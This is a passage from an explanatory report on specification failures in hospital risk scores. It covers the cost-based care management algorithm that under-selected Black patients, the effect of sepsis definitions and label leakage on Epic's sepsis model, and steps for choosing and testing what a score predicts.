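# Specification failures in hospital risk scores, and how to test for them before and after deployment

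## Risk scores in hospitals, and how a working model can harm patients

A hospital risk score is a number that estimates or ranks a patient's chance of a stated outcome, such as having sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), dying within six months, or returning to hospital within 30 days of going home. Software calculates the score from patient data such as age, diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results. Statisticians call the formula behind it a clinical prediction model. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate the chance that a condition is already present, from prognostic models, which estimate the chance that something will happen later. Researchers publish many models of both kinds, including more than 600 prognostic models for COVID-19, but very few reach routine use.

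Some of the scores that reach the wards alert a nurse or doctor when a patient's score passes a set level. Hospitals use others to choose who gets extra care, such as follow-up at home for patients at high risk of readmission. They also use scores to rank patients for a burdensome or scarce treatment, and a bad predicted outcome can then count against the patient. Someone with a high predicted risk of heart attack may get cholesterol-lowering drugs, whereas clinicians short of ventilators in a pandemic may keep them for the patients most likely to survive. Both examples come from van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

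Many American hospitals get their risk scores from the company that supplies their electronic health record. The largest of these companies, Epic Systems, had 42% of the US acute-care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Its models cover sepsis, deterioration on the ward, readmission, end-of-life care and missed appointments.

Hospitals also run many alerts that involve no prediction. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* (2016) describes one such system. Pharmacists reviewed the medication errors that staff had recorded between 2011 and 2013 and wrote rules for 150 drugs. When a physician submits an order, the software checks it against the rules and shows a warning, which the physician can accept or override. Anyone who doubts a rule can read it and dispute it. For a risk score, people choose an outcome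 and a set of past records, and a fitting procedure finds how much weight to give each fact to best reproduce that outcome. Much of the judgement that the pharmacists put into their rules drug by drug therefore goes into choosing the outcome. In practice the two approaches mix, because a score with an alarm level becomes the condition in a handwritten rule.

### From clinical aim to action

Several links connect what a hospital wants to what happens to a patient, and different people usually manage each one. The table traces these links for a ward that monitors patients for sepsis. In every row, the software runs exactly as its makers intended.

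| Link | On the ward | A gap that can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical aim | Treat sepsis earlier, so that fewer patients die | Nobody settles which patients the alert should help |
| Target: the recorded outcome that the model predicts | A sepsis diagnosis code in the chart | Some patients have sepsis and never receive the code |
| Recorded data | Vital signs, blood tests, orders | A missing test reflects a busy night, and the model treats it as a sign of health |
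| Score | An estimated risk for each patient | The estimates rank patients well but are all twice too high |
| Threshold: the score above which something happens | An alert at 10% risk | Nurses get more alerts than they can answer |
| Action | A nurse examines the patient and calls a doctor | The patient already has antibiotics, so the visit changes nothing |

Theoretical work has focused most on the step from aim to target. Hospitals often have no record of what they care about, so they use something they do record as a proxy. The best-known example is using the cost of a patient's care to stand in for how ill the patient is. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that even a target that is not a proxy and is recorded accurately can differ from what the clinician wants to know, because records describe what happened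 under the care patients actually received. Clinicians usually want to know what would happen if everybody got the same care.

Tal gives the example of skin cancer screening tools, whose developers use biopsy results as the target. Black patients in the US are typically diagnosed at a later stage of the disease, so the data may include too few of their early cancers, even if the biopsies are reliable. A dermatologist wants to predict the diagnosis a patient would have received if doctors had been equally good at finding the disease in everyone. No hospital has a record of that diagnosis, and better record-keeping would not provide one. Someone has to estimate how much the recorded diagnoses differ from it, using knowledge of how patients come to be tested and treated.

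### The accuracy measures on one invented ward

Suppose a ward has 1,000 encounters (hospital stays), and the patient has sepsis in 30 of them. A model scores each encounter and raises an alert when the score is above a threshold.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. At 60% it flags 18 of the 30 and misses 12. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it leaves alone. At 94% it leaves about 912 of the other 970 alone and raises about 58 false alarms. The staff thus receive about 76 alerts, of which 18 are real. The share of flagged patients who have the outcome is the positive predictive value, or PPV:

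PPV = 18 / (18 + 58) ≈ 24%

Roughly three alerts in four are false, even though the model's specificity sounds excellent. Sepsis is rare, so 6% of the patients without it outnumber 60% of the patients with it. With the same sensitivity and specificity but 70 septic patients in the 1,000, the model would raise 42 true alarms and about 56 false ones, and the PPV would rise to 43%. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found sepsis at that rate, in 7% of 38,455 hospitalisations, when they tested the first Epic Sepsis Model. A PPV measured at one hospital is therefore of little use to another unless the outcome is about equally common at both. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is misleading here, because the model scores 93% and a model that never raised an alert would score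 97%.

All these figures depend on the threshold. A lower one would catch more of the 12 missed patients but cause more false alarms. Discrimination, which does not depend on the threshold, is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The ward contains 30 × 970 = 29,100 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.90 means that the septic patient has the higher score in 26,190 of them. A model can easily have a high AUROC and a poor PPV. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports that the second version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 across four US health systems and 227,091 encounters, but still produced few true alerts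 relative to false ones.

A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. Among patients given a 10% risk, about one in ten should turn out to have sepsis, and the predicted risks for the whole ward should add up to about 30. AUROC cannot detect poor calibration because it uses only the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Dividing every estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

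Van Calster and colleagues also stress that good discrimination and calibration do not justify using a model, because neither accounts for how much a missed case or a needless intervention harms the patient. Two further reasons for caution have more to do with specification than with statistics.

First, every figure above comes from comparing the model with the record. Suppose that ten more patients on the ward had sepsis, that no doctor diagnosed it, and that the model flagged none of them. The record includes those ten among the 970 patients without sepsis, so not flagging them counts as correct. The model's measured sensitivity is still 60%, but it actually caught 18 of 40 cases, or 45%. The same problem arises with the subtler gaps that interest Tal, where a test against recorded outcomes will overstate how well the model predicts what the clinician wanted to know.

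Using a score also changes what happens to patients, sometimes in a way that makes the score look better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because the treatment has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and keeps the treatment for patients with the best predicted survival. The predictions are accurate, because fast-growing tumours kill sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped, and they now die earlier than before. This widens the difference in survival between the two groups and raises the model's AUROC, so the deployment would look like a success if the centre monitored only the AUROC.

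### What counts as a specification failure

The cancer centre's model predicts survival, as its designers intended, and has no bug. It causes harm because its design left out who benefits from treatment. This is a specification failure, which is harm from a model that does what it was designed to do, but whose design left out or misstated what was wanted.

The vocabulary comes from AI safety research. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) define specification as conveying to a machine learning system what its designers would like it to do. Rudner and Toner distinguish what the designers want (the ideal specification), the simplified objective the designers build in (the design specification) and what the system does in use (the revealed specification). They worry most about mismatches that no test setting exposes and that become visible only over long periods or at large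 scale. They add that a well-specified system can still do harm for other reasons. In hospitals, three of those reasons are easy to confuse with a faulty specification.

A coding error is one of them. British general practitioners use a calculator named QRISK2 to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In 2016 TPP, a company that had built the calculator into its record system, found that its version was translating some entries in the medical record wrongly. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* reports that codes had gone missing before TPP installed the tool, and that TPP then made mistakes in converting one coding system to another. A letter to doctors, reproduced in the trade magazine Pulse, warned that scores since 2009 might be inaccurate if the data had been filled in automatically from the record. Doctors who typed in the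 data by hand got the right score. The UK medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA (2016), reported that the errors had raised some scores and lowered others, that TPP had fixed them, and that the overall risk to the affected patients was low. Comparing the software's output with the published formula was enough to reveal the fault because the software departed from its design, but the same comparison would find nothing wrong at the cancer centre.

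A wrongly entered value is an even simpler problem. If a clerk records a positive test as negative, that patient's score is wrong until someone corrects the entry.

Other models have a reasonable target but predict it badly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled 22 studies of Epic's tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The average AUROC was 0.79 for deterioration, 0.76 for end-of-life care, 0.70 for readmission, 0.65 for sepsis and 0.62 for missed appointments. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, TechTarget reports. A missed appointment is about as clear an outcome as a hospital records, so the 0.62 probably reflects how little information charts contain about who will turn up. Collins and colleagues point out that many models described as "validated" performed poorly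 in their validation studies. Only 61% of the US hospitals using predictive models in 2023 had checked the models' accuracy on their own data, according to a survey described by MedTech Dive.

These types of failure can overlap. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* (2020), a study of the US Veterans Affairs health system, includes a laboratory test for which the system listed no abnormal cutoff. The software did not flag an abnormal result, and the clinician missed it. One could call that a set-up error or a gap in the specification, depending on whether anyone had decided what the cutoff should be. Changes in clinical recommendations or in how a ward works can also make an alert misfire, according to *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025), so a rule that was right when it was written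 can become wrong without any change to the code. Bad prediction and bad specification also overlap, because a vague or inconsistent target is hard to predict.

In doubtful cases, it helps to ask whether a model that predicted the recorded target perfectly would still have done the harm. A perfect forecast of cost would still steer extra care towards expensive patients, and a perfect forecast of survival would still have misled the cancer centre. But a perfect forecast of missed appointments would avoid most of the problems of a weak one. The question is less useful for missing data and thresholds, because neither would cause problems for a perfect predictor.

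### The failures, and three grades of evidence

Failures have been documented at nearly every step from setting a risk score's goal to acting on its result. A score can be designed to predict spending instead of illness, or to predict a condition at a point when doctors already know about it. Patients who received little care have sparse records, and good treatment can make a dangerous condition look safe in the data. When a score ranks patients for a scarce treatment, the order can depend on how many years of survival it counts. Even a correct alert may not help if staff have stopped reading alerts or can do nothing useful in response.

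The evidence for the consequences of these failures varies widely, so it helps to sort the claims into three grades. The highest is measured patient harm, where researchers compared patients' outcomes with and without the score and found more deaths, more complications or later treatment when it was in use. The middle grade is measured misallocation, where data show that care or alarms went to the wrong people but nobody has counted who became sicker as a result. The lowest grade covers harm that researchers modelled, that patients or critics alleged, or that a team caught before any clinician acted on the score. The radiotherapy example belongs in this grade, although its assumptions are realistic. The grades rank the strength of the evidence, not the severity of the fault, since a misallocation may have caused deaths that no study set out to count.

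## Choosing what the score predicts

The most thoroughly studied specification failure in a hospital risk score came from the choice of target. Hospitals and insurers across the United States used a commercial score to find patients who needed extra care, but the score predicted how much each patient would cost. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared it with both the patients' later spending and their later health. Outside researchers can rarely do this with a commercial product, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the model's inputs, target and scores.

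### An accurate model of the wrong thing

High-risk care management programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use scores to decide who gets one. The study covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All were insured. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who saw further information from the record and considered whether the programme would help.

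The model predicted a patient's total medical spending in the following year from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. Its developers left race out of the inputs.

Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether Black and White patients with the same score went on to have the same outcome. If R is the score, Y is the outcome and E stands for the average, an unbiased score satisfies:

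E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Whether Black and White patients with the same score have the same average outcome depends on which outcome is measured. For spending, they nearly do. In the top 5% of scores, later spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 and $4,995. A hospital that compared predicted with actual spending, even separately for each race, would have found nothing wrong.

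The equation does not hold when the outcome is illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was also 5.7 mmHg higher and their HbA1c (a measure of blood sugar over recent months) was 0.6 percentage points higher, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses do not fully explain the gap. Using earlier trials and cohort studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that differences of this size imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. They did not count deaths among the hospital's own patients, so they measured the misallocation but extrapolated the harm to health.

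The score could pass one test and fail the other because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The difference was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. The gap was not visible in average spending, which was higher for Black patients in the sample ($8,442 against $7,540), because they were also much sicker, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2.

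Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes. Poorer patients have more trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, even with insurance. Many Black patients have less trust in the health system, and some doctors treat them differently. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the preventive care they were offered. The model could reproduce these disparities without any information about race, because any item in the claims that predicted lower spending would lower the score.

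### The same patients under three targets

The researchers then trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The models differed only in what they predicted. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

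| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

As the top-right figures show, the 3% of patients with the highest predicted cost accounted for 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, and 14.1% of them were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that the models predict similarly well. Each does reasonably well on the outcomes it was not trained on, and the best and worst models for any one outcome differ by at most 4.4 percentage points. But the Black share of the top 3% differs by 12.6 points between models, almost doubling from the lowest to the highest. Someone who compared the models only on accuracy could easily treat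 them as interchangeable.

The models are not quite interchangeable. The one trained on chronic conditions captures about 40% more of those conditions than the cost model does (14.8% against 10.5%), but about a quarter less of the costs. A hospital that wants to find sick patients therefore has a reason to drop the cost target even if it never looks at race. Predicting avoidable cost is a compromise that keeps most of the ability to find expensive patients and still raises the share of selected patients who are Black by half.

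### Where the 46.5% comes from

The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. The researchers repeatedly replaced a relatively healthy White patient above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient from below it, until the next two candidates were equally ill.

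This procedure overstates the change a hospital could expect. It compares patients by the conditions they had in the year the score was meant to predict, which nobody knows when the choice is made. It also swaps in one direction only. A hospital that wanted the sickest patients would also bring in sick White patients from below the line, so the Black share would rise by less. *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, a set of slides by Mullainathan, one of the study's authors, gives 36.1% for the same kind of swap, so the figure also depends on details of the calculation. The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a change of target can do, because it comes from models that had to predict patients' health in advance.

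### The vendor's defence, and what doctors corrected

Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the product. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), it was Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group sold through its subsidiary Optum. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, asking the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The model did predict cost well, but the regulators objected to using predicted cost to decide who gets help.

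UnitedHealth's second defence, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, was that the score is one of many pieces of information for selecting patients, and that the most important is the doctor's knowledge of the patient. The study's enrolment figures allow a check on this. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had ignored race and drawn patients at random within each percentile of the score, at the rate it actually enrolled from that percentile. It would have been 26.9% if the hospital had taken the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each percentile.

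So the doctors changed the result very little, and perhaps not at all, since the study reports a P value of 0.83 for the difference between 19.2% and 18.3%. They also did not pick out the sickest patients of either race. The patients who enrolled had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% for a random draw within the percentiles and 6.4% if patients had been chosen by predicted illness. Doctors did not fully control enrolment, which also depended on factors such as which practice a patient attended and whether the patient lived in a nursing home. They may also have preferred patients who seemed likely to respond over the most ill. Clinicians elsewhere may correct their scores better, but at this hospital the doctors' judgement did not make up for the wrong target.

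Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, also told Fierce Healthcare that the study covered one academic medical centre, and she asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. The manufacturer's own data largely resolve the first point, as described below. Her question about use is stronger. A cost model does no harm in a budget forecast, and she said that good practice in choosing patients draws on several kinds of information. But the vendor sold the product partly for choosing patients, and a hospital told only that a tool "predicts risk" is likely to use it that way.

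### Replications and later changes

After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because the comparison used a measure of health, and health was now part of what the model predicted. A test against laboratory results would have been more independent.

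According to the paper, the two sides would keep working together and hoped to include the improvements in a future version. Neither Optum nor the researchers appear to have announced that a version with a different target reached customers. In *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026), a podcast episode from the American health policy organisation KFF, Obermeyer discussed how far the industry had come since the study, so people in the field evidently still consider the matter open.

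Two IBM researchers, Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), provided an independent check in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*. They used a US government survey that represents the civilian population outside institutions, and trained a model on people surveyed in 2014 and 2015 to predict who would be among the most expensive tenth. When they applied it to the next group of respondents, it selected 10.7% of White people and 6.8% of Black people. The Black people it selected had more chronic conditions than the White people it selected (5.2 against 4.9) and spent about twice as many nights in hospital over the following year (2.6 against 1.3). Singh and Ramamurthy call their work preliminary, and their model was not a commercial product, but their results show that the pattern can arise with a model other than Optum's and in patients beyond one hospital.

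### A test for the wrong target

Machine learning researchers call the target a label, and Obermeyer and his co-authors call this kind of failure label choice bias. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021) that it is harder to detect than other biases in algorithms. Comparing predictions with recorded outcomes can reveal that a model performs badly for a group because few of its members were in the training data, but the same comparison gives false reassurance when the target is at fault. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues conclude in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), a guide for health organisations, that no automatic check can find the problem, because a person first has to say what the model ought to predict.

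Once someone has stated which outcome the score should predict, a tester can rank patients by score and divide them into bands such as percentiles. The tester then calculates the average of that outcome in each band, separately for each group of patients. If the groups differ within a band, patients in one group have to be sicker than patients in the other to get the same score. Where a programme takes everyone above a threshold, the tester can compare the groups statistically at that threshold. The tester doesn't need the model's formula. Brookings, an American think tank, has published the same argument for regulators, who could audit a vendor's scores without asking for trade secrets.

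The test is only as good as its measure of the wanted outcome, which is usually another proxy. A chronic condition, for example, goes on record only if the patient sees a doctor and gets a diagnosis. In the survey that Singh and Ramamurthy used, Black respondents had slightly fewer of the listed conditions than White respondents (1.8 against 2.0), yet they rated their own health as worse and spent more nights in hospital. A tester who relied only on the count of conditions might have concluded that Black respondents were healthier. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the test with several measures, including laboratory values, although these too exist only for patients who have had laboratory tests.

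The guide lists other scores with the same kind of gap. Emergency departments in the US commonly sort arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which depends partly on how many resources a nurse expects the patient to use. Among equally urgent patients, resource use varies with race and insurance. The guide describes work at one academic medical centre where emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and the list was translated into diagnoses, test results and outcomes in the record. The index caught those conditions more often in White patients than in Black patients. Missed appointments can also be the wrong target, because a clinic may want to know who will choose not to come, but its records also include people who had no way of getting there. Models that use a billing code to stand for a disease have a similar weakness.

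Developers still have good reasons to run the simpler check, so it can be easy to stop there. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, a study of patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes), tested for bias by comparing predicted with observed costs in each racial group. It also compared sensitivity and specificity between groups for predicted hospital and emergency visits. These checks are sensible for a model that forecasts costs and visits, but the score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have passed the cost comparison too.

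### The case for predicting cost

Cost was a reasonable choice in several respects. Hospitals run care management programmes partly to save money, and the patients who would otherwise cost the most plausibly offer the largest savings. Obermeyer said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost efficiently summarises a patient's needs, is available in many datasets and requires no cleaning. There is no comparable single measure of illness. Predicting cost was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used scores, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

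*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) distinguishes developers who use cost as a stand-in for need from those who want to predict cost itself. It suggests that the first group choose a different target, such as the number of chronic diseases, and that the second correct for disparities while fitting the model.

Even for a hospital that cares only about saving money, avoidable cost would be a better target than total cost. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management does not reduce every kind of spending. It works mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A patient with a costly but stable condition may therefore rank high on total cost but offer almost no savings.

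A hospital that has only cost data can still reduce the problem. Singh and Ramamurthy kept the cost target but gave some records more weight in training to offset the difference between the races. Their model selected 11% of Black people and 9.9% of White people, while its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) fell from about 73% to 71%. They still say direct measures of health would be preferable. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) looks instead at the inputs. It returns to the care management case and tests how well simple and complex models trained on future cost identify patients who will have at least three chronic diseases a year later. It finds that leaving out some inputs can make a model both fairer and more accurate about need. An input such as past specialist visits may reflect access to care more than illness, so a model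 that uses it to predict cost more accurately can predict need less accurately.

### Need is not the same as benefit

A programme does the most good when its places go to the patients it would help most. These may not be the most expensive or the sickest patients, so replacing cost with illness does not solve the problem of finding them. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a difficult causal problem, which health systems avoid by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The paper's own alternative targets rely on a similar assumption.

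For any patient, the benefit is a difference between two predictions:

benefit = risk without the programme − risk with the programme

Suppose one patient has a 60% chance of an emergency admission next year, which the programme would lower to 57%, and another has a 30% chance, which it would lower to 15%. A score that predicts admissions perfectly will rank the first patient higher, because it estimates only the risk without the programme. But giving 100 places to patients like the first would prevent about 3 admissions, while giving them to patients like the second would prevent about 15. Something like this could happen if the sickest patients already have specialists looking after them, or have diseases that extra nursing cannot slow.

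The highest-risk patients may in fact gain the most, but there is little evidence either way. *On the Impact of Predictive Analytics–Driven Disease Management Interventions* (2022) notes that disease management programmes have had limited success and that few studies have tested whether prediction improves them. It evaluated a programme for people with chronic heart failure that used a model to choose whom to contact. The programme reduced medical spending in the following year compared with traditional outreach, even though the researchers expected the people the model selected to cost more. This result is encouraging for selection by risk, but it does not show whether another group of patients would have gained more from the same attention.

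Estimating benefit directly is harder than estimating risk because the hospital sees each patient's outcome either with the programme or without it, but never both. When there are too few places for all eligible patients, the most reliable way to learn who benefits is to offer the places at random and compare how each kind of patient does with and without the programme. Some transplant systems already rank patients by estimated benefit, which has caused other difficulties.

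A hospital that ranks patients by estimated benefit must still choose which outcome to measure. If it measures money saved, patients on whom the health system spends too little may again rank low, because there is less spending to reduce. A hospital may also decide to help the sickest patients first, even if others would gain more. That aim is defensible, and predicted illness is then close to the right target. But the hospital should state this aim rather than assume that the patients with the greatest need would also benefit most.

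### A procedure for choosing a target

The steps below apply whether a hospital builds its own model or buys one. They draw mostly on the experiments above and the guide by Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues.

1. State the aim as a decision and a result. "Find high-risk patients" is too vague to test. "Offer 300 people a nurse for a year, so that fewer of them need emergency admission" says who will act, how many places there are and what should improve. It also shows which errors matter. In a programme with a fixed number of places, a wrong choice takes a place from someone else, whereas an emergency department can afford some unnecessary early assessments if it misses fewer critical patients.

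2. Find out what any existing score predicts, and list the alternatives. Staff may not know. In the guide's example, the head of the team using a score says that it "predicts risk", and only the developer's promotional material reveals that it predicts a year's medical costs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* asks whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The hospital should ask this about every candidate, and note which patients could have the problem without its appearing in the data. For care management, the list would include total cost, avoidable cost, active chronic conditions and some laboratory values.

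3. Train the same model on each target, with the same patients and inputs, and test it on patients whom it has not seen. If the vendor does not allow retraining, compare the existing scores with each candidate outcome instead. Small hospitals can attempt this too. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents a method called AEquity, which its authors used to compare total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as targets on a sample of only 1,024 patients. They report that it could identify the least biased of the three.

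4. Compare who is selected at the actual number of places. Overall accuracy hides most of what changes, as the three-model experiment showed. The hospital should look at how many patients appear on every list, how ill the selected patients are in each group, and which groups gain or lose places. Reading some of the records of patients whom one target selects and another leaves out will often explain the difference. If the programme already exists, the hospital should also check whether its past patients with high scores benefited more than those with lower ones.

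5. Record the choice and the reason for it. The record should name the wanted outcome, the target actually used, the known gap between them and the alternatives that the hospital rejected, with the results for each. A hospital that moved from total cost to chronic conditions on the figures above would write down that its top group now accounts for 12.1% of costs instead of 16.5%, and why it accepted that. If it kept the cost target, it would have to write down that the Black patients it selects are sicker than the White patients with the same score.

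## Defining the outcome and the moment of prediction

A model that predicts cost when the hospital cares about illness has the wrong target. Sepsis alerts have a less obvious problem. They target the right condition, but someone has to decide which patients had sepsis and when it began, and neither is clear from the hospital record. Developers need both decisions to train a model and evaluators need them to grade it, and the same model can look excellent or useless depending on what they decide.

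### A condition with no recorded onset

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection gets out of control and damages its own organs. A patient with pneumonia may start with a fever and a fast pulse. Hours later, the patient's blood pressure drops and the kidneys begin to fail. The sepsis began at some point in between. Karandeep Singh, who helped test the first Epic model at Michigan, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain of sepsis afterwards but often cannot tell while it is developing.

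Researchers therefore use rules that a computer can apply to the medical record. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three common rules to the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Research and model development | Federal reporting on hospital quality | Public health surveillance |
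| Evidence required | Culture and antibiotics, plus worsening organ function | At least two signs of inflammation, plus organ dysfunction | Culture and sustained antibiotics, plus organ dysfunction |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |

A culture is a laboratory test that tries to grow bacteria from blood or another body fluid. Doctors order one when they suspect an infection, so Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event both depend on what a doctor did. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected gets no culture or antibiotics, and so does not count as having sepsis under either definition. A model trained on these definitions learns to treat such patients as healthy, even though an alert would have helped them most.

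The recorded onset can also come too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. A model that perfectly predicted Sepsis-3 onset one hour ahead would therefore have alerted them, on average, six hours after they would have started treatment. This estimate comes from only eight cases, and the true gap may be smaller because sepsis is probably easier to spot in a written vignette than on a busy ward.

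### Version 1: sepsis as doctors recognised it

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from the record, and it rescored each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic built it from more than 400,000 encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

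Singh identifies two problems with how Epic defined sepsis as the model's target. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if hospitals had billed for it, although billing practice differs between hospitals and departments. It also set the onset at the time the clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh explains that the model therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians had noticed, at the time they noticed them. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs.

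Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. Wong and colleagues found 0.63 when they tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan, using a definition of sepsis closer to those of the federal agencies and counting only scores from before onset. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

An alert could have made a difference in even fewer cases. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 involved sepsis. In 660 of those, the patient received timely antibiotics anyway. In the remaining 183, or 7% of all sepsis cases, treatment was late. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one patient whose treatment was late.

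Singh also said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. Both AUROCs can be correct, because Epic measured how well the model predicted the sepsis that doctors would recognise and bill for, and the Michigan researchers tested it against sepsis itself. But a hospital buys an alert to find the patients its doctors would otherwise find late or not at all. Even a model that predicted Epic's original target perfectly would have missed every patient whose sepsis no one recognised.

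### How a score can read a doctor's suspicion

Suppose a nurse tells a doctor that a patient looks unwell. The doctor suspects sepsis and at 14:10 orders a blood culture, antibiotics and a lactate test, which shows whether the tissues are getting enough oxygen. The orders appear in the record at once, and the model recalculates its score at 14:15. In the training data, patients with new antibiotic orders often turned out to have sepsis, so the score jumps from 3 to 8 and triggers an alert. At 14:55 a laboratory result shows that the kidneys are failing, and the patient now meets the definition of sepsis.

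An evaluator who compares the time of the alert with the recorded onset of sepsis will count a correct prediction with 40 minutes' warning. But the doctor had already suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics five minutes before the alert. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that the model's inputs include information that reveals the outcome. Antibiotic orders do predict sepsis in past records, so the leakage is not a bug in the model.

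Removing antibiotics from the inputs would not fully solve the problem. A lactate result exists only because someone ordered the test, and clinicians may measure the pulse and blood pressure more often once they are worried about a patient. Jenna Wiens, who led a later Michigan study, said in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that some of the data behind the Epic model probably unintentionally encoded clinicians' suspicion.

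### Counting only predictions made before treatment

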